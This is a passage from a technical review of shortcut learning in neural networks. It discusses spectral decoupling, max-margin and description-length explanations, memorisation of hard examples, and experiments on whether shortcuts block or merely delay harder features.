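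The method had large effects in several of their tests. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on test images altered slightly to mislead the network. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (92.8% and 92.9%).

Two other tests used training sets in which the shortcut sometimes gave the wrong answer. In one, the network classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and the celebrity's gender served as the shortcut. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

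In the other test, a handwritten digit's colour usually indicated the right label during training and the wrong one during evaluation. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so the penalty had not stopped the network from learning the colour. But it had made the network less confident about the colour, which allowed the digit's shape to override it when both were present.

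These gains depended on careful tuning. The researchers used the test set to help choose the settings for the coloured digits. For the portraits, they used a variant that pulls scores towards a chosen value instead of zero and has four numbers to tune.

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) tested the method on images of prostate tissue. They cut small squares out of 25% of the healthy training samples and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so that the squares suggested healthy tissue. In the test, only cancerous samples had squares. The simple penalty did not help. The four-number variant raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, compared with 87.5% for a control network trained with squares in every image. The researchers had to tune the variant extensively on the test images, and small changes to the settings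 lowered accuracy significantly. They treat the result only as a demonstration that the method can influence which features a network learns.

### Large margins as a rival explanation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain the preference for shortcuts by the solution that training approaches. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss brings the direction of its weights closer to that of the max-margin solution. Of all the sets of weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this solution has the smallest sum of squares.

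In the two-feature classifier with a perfect shortcut, the core feature alone would need a weight of 1 to reach that margin, and the shortcut alone would need 0.5. The smallest solution uses both, with 0.4 on the shortcut and 0.2 on the core feature, and has size 0.45. The shortcut gets more weight because a strong feature needs less weight to produce the same margin. The final weights therefore favour the shortcut by the same 2 to 1 ratio as the updates during training.

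*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses the max-margin solution to explain reliance on shortcuts. Separating images by the intended features takes larger weights as the number of images grows, and the model can avoid this growth for every image that the shortcut classifies correctly. The paper also proves bounds on the weight of a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1. The bounds imply that this weight approaches at least about 1 as the shortcut comes to fit the whole training set. Reversing the shortcut's sign then lowers a margin of 1 by about 2, so the model gives the wrong answer.

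Puli and colleagues ask why a model would depend on a shortcut when another feature predicts the label better. In their data, the intended feature is always right, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time but ten times as strong. The other 298 features are noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. They prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if there are enough noise features and the shortcut is both strong enough and wrong on fewer than a tenth of the examples.

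They also object that spectral decoupling works on this dataset even though the dataset violates the assumptions of the starvation theorem. They think it works because it makes margins more equal. They prove that when their data has fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must rely only on the perfect feature. They tested spectral decoupling and three other losses that discourage large margins on bird photographs, celebrity portraits and online comments. All four improved accuracy on the worst-scoring group in each dataset.

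But the proof about equal margins depends on the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. If the shortcut were always right, a classifier that used only the shortcut would also have equal margins, so discouraging large margins would not push a network to learn anything else.

Puli and colleagues also give a better estimate of how much spectral decoupling helps, because they tuned the ordinary model's learning rate and weight decay to do well on the worst-scoring group. On the portraits, this model scored 72.8% on that group, and the model trained with spectral decoupling scored 81.4%. That is a gain of about 9 points, compared with 43 in the experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but much of the larger gain may have come from a weak baseline.

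Limiting margins does not always remove the preference for shortcuts. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear network's weights approach the same proportions as under squared loss. Those proportions still favour a shortcut that covers most of the data, provided examples vary within each group. Lim and colleagues conclude that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning.

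The fading push isn't a necessary cause either. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a loss equal to minus the margin, whose push stays the same however confident the network is. In their data, one feature separates the classes fairly well with a single cut-off. Using a second feature as well improves accuracy but requires a more complex boundary. They prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent ends up using only the first feature. When trained with a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each slope, the network learned to use both. But Adam had made no difference to the crescents, so whether changing the optimiser helps depends on the data.

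### Hinge loss and squared loss

Hinge loss and squared loss produce different pushes from cross-entropy:

| Loss | Formula | Push on an example with margin m |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1 − p, which fades but never reaches zero |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below a margin of 1, and 0 above it |
| Squared | ½(1 − m)² | 1 − m, which is zero at a margin of 1 and negative above it |

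For the two-feature classifier with a perfect shortcut, all three losses give the shortcut twice the weight of the core feature. Every example changes the weights in the same direction, and the loss determines only the size of the change. The choice of loss can affect which feature gets more weight only when the examples differ from one another.

Hinge loss speeds up learning. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that in their model the score grows exponentially under hinge loss until the margin reaches 1, whereas under cross-entropy it eventually grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time. But once an example reaches a margin of 1 under hinge loss, it gives no signal for any feature, so learning stops if a shortcut brings every example to that margin.

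Under squared loss, a wide network learns each pattern of the kernel independently of the others. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that squared loss therefore avoids starvation, which would explain some evidence that it produces more robust models. However, a single pattern can mix the shortcut with the intended skill, so the network may not learn those two independently. Lim and colleagues' result also shows that squared loss can favour shortcuts. The target score is also hard to choose, because some photographs of cats show much clearer signs of a cat than others.

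### When starvation keeps noise out

Starvation can also prevent a network from learning accidents of the training data. Suppose that every cat in a set of photographs has visible whiskers, and that 1% of the cat pictures, but none of the dog pictures, happen to have a smudge in one corner. The bound for a feature present in 1% of a class implies that a network trained to 99.99% confidence would give a picture with only the smudge at most a 52% probability of being a cat. Starvation is useful here because the smudge is an accident, but the same calculation would apply if the rare feature were a real sign of a cat.

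Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why networks do well on new data, because it makes them ignore the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues add that it helps only if the dominant feature remains reliable. In the hair-colour test, gender was a useful clue for most portraits, and average accuracy fell by three points when spectral decoupling made the network rely on it less.

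The protection can also fail when the shortcut gets some training examples wrong. Puli and colleagues' linear model fitted about a hundred such examples using the noise.

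## What happens when a few hard examples remain unsolved

In most training sets, unlike the chess book, the shortcut gets some examples wrong. According to premise 3, these hard examples change the weights too little to produce the intended skill.

### The share of the push that comes from hard examples

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 examples with two possible answers each, the shortcut gets 900 right and 100 wrong. As before, each example pushes on the model's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. The table adds up the pushes for an untrained model and for two models that use only the shortcut.

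| Model | Push from 900 shortcut examples | Push from 100 hard examples | Share from hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Trusts the shortcut at 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Trusts the shortcut at 99% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

When the model reaches 99% confidence, the total push has fallen from 500 units to 108, but the hard examples supply 99 of those units. They push almost twice as hard as they did before training because the model is now confidently wrong about them.

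In the two-feature classifier, hard examples push the shortcut weight down and shortcut examples push it up. At 99% confidence the downward push is eleven times as large, so the next training step lowers the weight. If confidence falls from 99% to 90%, the loss on the 900 solved shortcut examples rises from 9 to 95, but the loss on the 100 hard ones falls from 461 to 230, so the total loss falls. At 90% the two pushes cancel exactly.

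The core feature is right on every example, so every example pushes its weight in the same direction. The total push is 108 units at 99% confidence and 180 at 90%. If the intended skill is available as a single ready-made feature, a tenth of the examples is therefore enough for the model to learn it. For premise 3 to hold, something other than a weak total signal has to stop the model from learning the skill. The hard examples might pull the weights in conflicting directions, training might end too soon, or there might be too few hard examples to reveal the rule. Memorising them might also be easier than learning the skill.

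### Pushes that cancel one another

A network is unlikely to have a single weight dedicated to a skill such as recognising paraphrases. One hard question may require it to link "receiving a degree" with "graduating", and another may require it to link a "presidential residence" with where a president lives. If the weight changes needed for these links interfere with each other, the hard examples can together produce little learning even when each has a large gradient.

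Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured interference in language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. If Δᵢ is the change in the loss on token i over a stretch of training, the interference is

D = 1 − |ΣΔᵢ| / Σ|Δᵢ|

D is 0 when every token improves. If 60 tokens improve by one unit each and 40 get worse by one unit each, D is 0.8, and the overall gain is a fifth of what it would be without interference.

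Early in training, the loss of these models abruptly began to fall more slowly. During the slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes progress ten times slower, while the average size of the individual changes fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. So learning can stall because the individual changes oppose one another, even when they are still large. But Mircea and colleagues did not separate shortcut examples from hard ones, and the gradients already opposed one another a good deal at the start of training, so their results make this explanation of premise 3 plausible but do not test it.

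Small groups of examples can also affect training disproportionately. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) describes such groups and proves that the effect occurs in a two-layer linear network under a simple model of the data.

### Ending training too soon

Even without any conflict, a model can take a long time to reduce its reliance on a shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* calls one cause of this "statistical skew". The effect is easiest to see in the two-feature classifier when both features have strength 1 and the shortcut is right on a fraction a of the examples. The paper uses exponential loss, e^(−m), which behaves much like cross-entropy once the margin m is large. With t standing for the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights are

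shortcut weight = ½ log[(1 + 2at) / (1 + 2(1 − a)t)]

core weight = ½ log[(1 + 2at)(1 + 2(1 − a)t)]

For a = 0.9, the shortcut weight rises to about 1.10 and stays there, while the core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The shortcut weight is 17% of the core weight at t = 1,000 and 8% at t = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much training only roughly halves the model's relative reliance on the shortcut. The paper proves that this ratio also shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t in a wider class of tasks, and more slowly when the shortcut is right more often.

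However, this classifier gets the hard examples right from the first step. At t = 1,000 it would make a mistake only if a misleading shortcut were almost six times as strong as in training. Statistical skew therefore explains why some reliance on the shortcut remains, but not why a model would leave hard examples unsolved. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that large learning rates reduce reliance on the shortcut in tasks of the same kind. According to the formula, a learning rate ten times larger would lower the ratio at t = 1,000 only from 17% to 13%, so the benefit probably has another cause as well.

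Language models give clearer evidence that the length of training matters. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) uses MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. A shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails on pairs like "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". Only 727 training pairs, or 0.2%, contradict the shortcut this plainly.

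The researchers trained BERT for 20 passes through the data and tested it on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose the shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. It reached 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in an earlier study and about 50% for guessing. RoBERTa-large, which has more parameters and saw ten times as much text in pretraining, reached 77.1%.

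They also tracked a broader group of hard pairs, in which at least 80% of the second sentence's words appeared in the first. The training loss on this group took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind kept improving until about the tenth pass, so BERT was not only memorising.

This learning may come late because the hard pairs' share of the total push grows only as the model becomes surer of the other pairs. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% on the 727 plainest hard pairs. If it is 99% sure of the correct answer on all other pairs, the 727 supply about 15% of the total push. If it is 99.9% sure, they supply about 65%. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off may therefore stop just as the hard pairs begin to supply much of the push.

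### Too few examples to reveal the rule

Tu and colleagues also removed hard pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, to near chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. The pretrained models had learned to handle HANS from the hard pairs in MNLI, not from pretraining alone.

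A second task gave a different result. The models had to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and the shortcut was to answer yes if both contain the same words. Only 247 of the 364,000 training pairs contradict the shortcut. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, no better than the 40.6% scored by a BERT without pretraining.

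When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with 11,990 training examples. PAWS sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar, so 247 examples were probably too few to teach the skill, but they still helped. In a version of BERT trained on several related tasks at once, removing 228 hard pairs lowered accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing the same number of random pairs lowered it to 44.3%.

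Having too few examples is a different problem from having a weak signal. A model might fit all 247 pairs perfectly without there being enough evidence to distinguish the intended rule from other rules that fit them. A shortcut can also increase the number of examples the model needs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two signs agree or differ. It proves that a sample size taken from theoretical work on data without shortcuts is insufficient once the data also contain a linear shortcut.

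The number of examples cannot explain every failure. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, the models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, averaged 40.1% when 10% of the data were spurious and 37.1% when 90% were. On another task, models trained to reproduce given answers scored zero at both levels, so the shortage of reliable examples at 90% cannot have caused their failure.

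### Memorising the hard examples

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* uses artificial data to isolate the effect of memorisation. The core feature always predicts the correct label, while the shortcut does so on 90% of the examples but is strong enough for the model to learn it faster. In one version, the inputs contain only these two features. The model learns the shortcut first, then the hard examples shift it to the core feature, and it classifies new hard examples correctly. In the other version, each input also contains random noise unique to that example. The model uses the noise to fit the hard training examples, keeps the shortcut, and fails on new hard examples.

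The share of hard examples is the same in both versions, so a weak signal cannot explain the difference. The paper also proves the result for linear models, under conditions that include a large training set, many noise features and a sufficiently strong shortcut. In that setting, the opportunity to memorise keeps the model from learning the core feature. The experiment does not cover skills that the network would have to build from many weights.

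Larger networks can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of models that classified hair colour in celebrity portraits and birds in photographs. They divided each dataset into four groups by label and shortcut, and weighted the groups equally in the loss. The table shows each model's error on its worst group.

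| Task | Model | Error in training | Error on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Portraits | Networks wide enough to fit every example | 0% | over 60% |
| Birds | Best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds | Models large enough to fit every example | 0% | 42.4% or more |

The large models had solved every hard training example, but in a way that didn't carry over to new ones. Without the equal weighting, small models also did badly on the worst group, so preventing memorisation is not enough by itself.

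Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how much a large model must memorise under each rule. In their artificial data the core feature is noisy, so a model that uses it must memorise some examples from every group, while a model that uses the shortcut must memorise only the hard examples. They prove that the squared size of the weights grows with the number of hard examples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. Training favours small weights, and therefore the shortcut. When at most about one example in 2,000 is hard and several other conditions hold, a large enough linear model gets at least two thirds of some group wrong, while a small one can keep every group's error below a quarter.

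A noisy core feature is not essential. The max-margin bounds in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* apply when the intended features classify every example correctly. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the hard examples, divided by the size needed to fit all of them. The weight w of a shortcut with values +1 and −1 then lies between

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

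The rarer the hard examples, the smaller r is. If r is below 1/16, w is above one half, so reversing the shortcut turns a margin of 1 into a mistake. If r is close to 1, w must be close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues also ran a test close to the control that the reading comprehension experiments lacked. They kept the smallest group of portraits and randomly removed pictures from the other three until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had an error of 15.1% on its worst group, compared with over 60% for large networks trained on everything. The smallest group was the same size in both cases, so the higher error came from the extra pictures in the other groups, which had made the shortcut worth using.

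More recent work has looked for memorised examples inside networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on the bird photographs and then zeroed up to three of its channels (sets of filter outputs). Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 percentage points for the hard groups but by no more than about 2 points for the others. Accuracy on new hard pictures stayed fairly stable, which suggests that those channels stored information about particular training pictures. *FairDropout* (2025) likewise finds that changing a network's answers requires altering fewer neurons for hard examples than for others.

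Fragile answers are not always memorised ones, however, since a network that is only barely right about an example will change its answer after a small disturbance. The accuracy figures from You and colleagues also show that memorisation was far from complete:

| Hard group | Training pictures correct | New pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

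Memorisation could explain the gap of about 12 points in each row, but not why the network got more than half of the training landbirds on water wrong. Some hard examples did remain unsolved here, as in premise 3, although the experiment does not show why.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. They find that a model with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and memorise the random labels too. This is useful when the exceptions to a rule really are arbitrary, like irregular verbs. But if a network has learned a shortcut, the same ability lets it memorise the hard examples as exceptions to the shortcut, even though a better rule would cover both the easy and the hard examples.

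### When the intended rule repays its cost

Marty and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much data makes the better rule worth learning. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, with a total cost in bits of

total cost = L + Nℓ

Here L is the cost of learning the rule, N the number of training examples, and ℓ the average cost of a label under the final model. A shortcut has a smaller L but a larger ℓ, so the intended rule has the lower total when

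N > (L of intended rule − L of shortcut) / (ℓ of shortcut − ℓ of intended rule)

If the intended rule takes 3,000 more bits to learn than the shortcut but saves 0.3 bits per example, it uses fewer bits in total once there are more than 10,000 examples. If it saves only 0.03 bits per example, that takes more than 100,000 examples.

The saving depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose the intended rule is always right, and a model that uses the shortcut is exactly as confident as the shortcut is reliable. For a rule that costs 3,000 extra bits, the crossover then depends on the share of hard examples as follows:

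| Share of hard examples | Bits saved per example | Examples needed | Hard examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 6,400 | 640 |
| 5.3% | 0.30 | 10,000 | 530 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 37,000 | 370 |
| 0.3% | 0.03 | 100,000 | 310 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 263,000 | 260 |

The total number of examples needed rises about fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of hard examples falls by more than half. On this account, a small share of hard examples is not an obstacle if there are enough of them. Memorisation doesn't change the totals much, because listing the exceptions takes about as many bits as the shortcut's mistakes already require.

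The table also implies that adding shortcut examples should never make a perfect intended rule less attractive. With 300 hard examples, the rule saves about 1,400 bits in a set of 3,000 and 2,400 bits in a set of 30,000. Removing shortcut examples helped in the portrait experiment, but that result can still be consistent with the table if the intended feature is noisy. A rule that is wrong on 5% of examples needs 0.29 bits per label, which is fewer than a shortcut that is wrong on 10% but more than one that is wrong on 1%, however much data there is. In the second case, training favours the shortcut because it is more predictive, so the portrait result would not support an explanation based on how hard each feature is to learn. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, which implies that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions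 as long as new data resemble the training data.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below five or not. The digit's shape always predicted the right answer, and in one experiment its colour did so 75% of the time. They first used prequential coding to estimate the description length of each rule separately. They then trained new networks on images with both features, using training sets of many sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

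Networks relied on colour when trained on small sets and on shape when trained on large ones. The researchers repeated the comparison while changing how reliable or complex the features were. Across all these settings, including some with a third feature, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were close to the observed values.

The test is strong because the estimated costs did not depend on which rule the networks learned. But the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the features were easy to separate. The change was also more gradual than the theory predicts, since networks near the crossover used both features.

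The crossover occurs as the dataset gets larger. Each network started from scratch, so the experiment does not show a network switching rules during training. Training stopped after three passes without enough improvement, and the evidence from MNLI suggests that such a stopping rule can cut off late learning from hard examples. The theory also does not explain how gradient descent, which uses only the local slope of the loss, arrives at the rule with the shortest description.

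### When more data favours an unreliable feature

More data does not always lead to the intended rule. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so a digit's shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common sources, and the label each colour indicated depended on the source. Colour was therefore useless alone but predicted the label perfectly when combined with the source. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 50 patterns used only by that image's source. A network that learned all 100 patterns could identify the source and use it with the colour to predict every label.

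The combination of patterns and colour takes many bits to learn, but it saves about 0.61 bits per example compared with shape. As the theory predicted, networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the patterns at larger ones. Since the patterns belong to particular sources, a network that depends on them can fail on images from a new source. In this case, the preference for simple rules kept networks from relying on an unreliable feature only until the dataset grew large enough.

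The intended rule may thus be best only within a range of dataset sizes. Suppose it overtakes the shortcut at 10,000 examples, and a complex but unreliable feature takes 20,000 more bits to describe than the intended rule but saves another 0.1 bits per example. That feature overtakes the intended rule at 200,000 examples. If it took only 500 more bits to describe, it would overtake the shortcut at 8,750 examples, and the intended rule would not be best at any dataset size.

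*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in small transformers during training. In one task, a transformer saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next one. It could count the balls seen so far, which works for any urn, or memorise the urns used in training and work out which one the balls came from. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but is more complex. With a moderate number of training urns, the transformers first behaved as if they were counting and later as if they had memorised the urns, which made their predictions worse on new urns.

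They modelled the preference for memorising, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, as

γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much memorising lowers the loss, and ΔK is a measure of its extra complexity. The constants γ and α, and a third that sets how heavily complexity counts, come from fitting the formula to the transformers' predictions. Unlike in the formula for datasets, the evidence grows more slowly than N. If α were 0.5, for example, halving ΔL would mean the change took four times as many training steps to arrive.

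With these three constants, the model's predictions in the urn task had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers' predictions. More urns delayed the change because there was more to memorise. Wider networks changed earlier, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for large image classifiers.

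## Whether the harder skill is blocked, delayed or only left unused

When trained on 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF remained much better at shortcut questions than at hard ones. The gap has at least three possible causes. Training may have blocked the harder skill, so nothing in the network links "receiving a degree" with "graduating". It may have delayed the skill, which would then appear with more training. Or the network may already represent the link but not use it when it picks an answer.

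All three produce the same wrong answers, so it takes other measurements to separate them.

| Claim | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Train a simple classifier to read the harder feature from the network's internal values | It does no better than it would with an untrained network |
| Delayed | Keep training and testing | Scores on new hard examples eventually rise |
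| Unused | Fit a new output layer on examples where the shortcut doesn't help | Scores on new hard examples rise, though the rest of the network is the same |

Researchers randomise a feature in the test examples and see whether the network's answers change. If they don't, the network isn't using the feature, but the harder skill could be blocked or only unused.

### Answers that ignore the harder feature

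Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which every feature has a known complexity. Each input is a list of 50 numbers. One, the linear feature, is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features, along each of which the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating the classes takes four cuts. Each feature alone is enough to identify the class every time.

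To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled them among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the slab features at once left the networks' answers and confidence essentially unchanged. The result was the same with 249 slab features. Yet the same kinds of network could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples once the linear feature was removed.

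They found the same pattern in images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had to classify the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear feature, a three-band slab feature and noise. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their starting values. The theorem comes close to showing that the slab feature is blocked, but it covers only a short period of training.

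In these experiments the simple feature is always right, so there are no hard examples. Shah and colleagues therefore ran another test in which a linear feature was right only 95% of the time and seven-band slab features were always right. The networks still ignored the slab features. They scored about 95% on new examples, although any one slab feature would have given them 100%. On the training examples they scored between 98% and 99.9%, more than the linear feature alone allows, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions.

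This last result is the most surprising, because the networks did not use a better predictor that was available. But it comes from the artificial data, not the image pairs. In the hard examples there, the linear feature is wrong only when its value is close to zero, so a network that relies on it is only slightly wrong and may need only a small adjustment to memorise them. In the image pairs, a network that relies on the digit would be much further from the right answer when the digit contradicts the photograph below it.

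Morwani and colleagues extend the randomisation test to data without ready-made features. They look for a few directions in the input that determine a network's output, so that replacing the rest of the input with that of another example hardly changes the output. They also check whether a second network can classify well using only what the first one ignored. Networks with one hidden layer met both conditions on the bird photographs and on a small set of ImageNet classes. This is good evidence that networks also leave useful information unused in ordinary images, but it again concerns only what the networks use for their answers.

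### Reading the photograph from inside the network

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) returned to the image pairs and looked at the network's internal values. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images with a zero or a one in the top half. The bottom half, which always determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

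They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label from the network's last convolutional layer. They fitted it to a balanced set of images in which the top digit did not predict the label. This is a better test than blanking out the top half, because a blank space has few white pixels and so resembles a one, which a network that relied on the digit would still use as a cue.

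When the top digit always agreed with the label, the network got every image wrong in its worst group of mismatched pairs. The linear classifier could still classify the bottom half well when it showed a digit or an item of clothing, so in those two cases the harder feature was present but unused. The classifier did much worse on the pairing that Shah and colleagues had studied, where the bottom half is a photograph of a car or truck.

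With 99% agreement the exception disappeared, and the linear classifier almost matched a network trained on the bottom halves alone, for photographs as well as for digits and clothing. One contradictory image in every hundred was enough for the network to represent the photograph, whether or not it used the photograph. The image pairs therefore support the claim that a shortcut can block a much harder feature, but only when the shortcut never fails.

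In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) examined the case with perfect agreement in more detail, using a plain four-layer network. He split its weight matrices into separate directions, the strongest of which usually affect a network's output most. After ordinary training, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected digits and carried little signal from the photograph.

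Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images, preventing each one from using the three strongest directions in every weight matrix of every earlier network. In the first networks, swapping the digit for the other one made almost every answer wrong, and swapping the photograph changed nothing. In later networks, swapping the photograph made more than 60% of the answers wrong. The networks could therefore learn to use the photograph, but only after losing the easiest ways of reading the digit.

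Yunis also trained a classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks together. It was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, while guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence that the early networks had learned anything about the photograph. Yunis warns that the figures are probably too high because the classifier was nearly as large as the original network, so it may have learned much of the distinction itself. Even random weights pass on some information about an image. The 4.2-point difference between early and late rounds is also about the same as the 3.9-point spread among the late ones.

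In an earlier experiment, the Muon optimiser made a network rely on a faint pixel sooner, but it did not lead this network to use the photograph. Recognising a truck in a photograph is hard for more reasons than faintness, and evening out the sizes of the updates does not make the task any simpler.

### How much a shortcut delays the harder feature

A network that memorises its hard examples has little left to learn from them, so more training on the same data may not reveal that the harder skill was only delayed. *Complexity Matters* avoids this problem by generating new examples throughout training. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one task the label is the product of the values at ten positions, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among them is odd or even. The shortcut is the product of the values at four other positions, which is much easier to learn and agrees with the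 label on a fraction λ of the examples.

The training time needed to learn the ten-position rule changed little until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended rule slowed learning considerably. With λ at 0.99, the network still learned the intended rule perfectly in the end, so the shortcut delayed the harder feature but did not block it.

The size of the pushes explains part of the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut and is exactly as confident as the shortcut is reliable, while the rest has learned nothing yet. Shortcut examples make up a share λ of the data, and each pushes with strength 1 − λ. Hard examples make up a share 1 − λ, and each pushes with strength λ. The average push towards the intended rule is

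λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the shortcut, the average push would be ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the intended rule by

4λ(1 − λ)

| How often the shortcut is right | Gradient for the intended rule, compared with no shortcut |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0 |

A simpler shortcut causes a longer delay because it brings the gradient down to this lower level sooner. Even the 4% of the gradient that remained at 99% was enough for the network to learn the intended rule, because training continued on new examples.

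Both conditions can fail in practice. Many networks trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples never learned the ten-position rule well, whereas networks with unlimited data learned it late. The paper also finds that separate groups of units learn the two rules, and proves that, under certain conditions, units that have learned the shortcut receive no gradient for the harder rule. A small network may therefore have too few units left to learn the harder rule.

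### A word-frequency rule that may slow a better one

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied delayed learning in small transformers that predict the next token in a sequence. Each sequence comes from a different Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one, so the transformer has to work out these probabilities from the sequence itself.

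A simple way to predict the next token is to count how often each token has appeared. In the sequence AABAABAAB, two letters in three are A, so this method gives A a probability of about two thirds. A better method counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The last letter is B, and A followed both earlier Bs, so A is very likely to come next.

A two-layer transformer quickly reached the accuracy of the simple method and then improved very little for a long time. Its loss later dropped suddenly, almost to the lowest possible level, as it switched to the better method. The training data had not changed, so the better method had only been delayed. A one-layer transformer never switched, probably because of its design rather than because the simple method blocked the better one. The usual solution needs one layer to look at the previous token and another to find matching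 cases.

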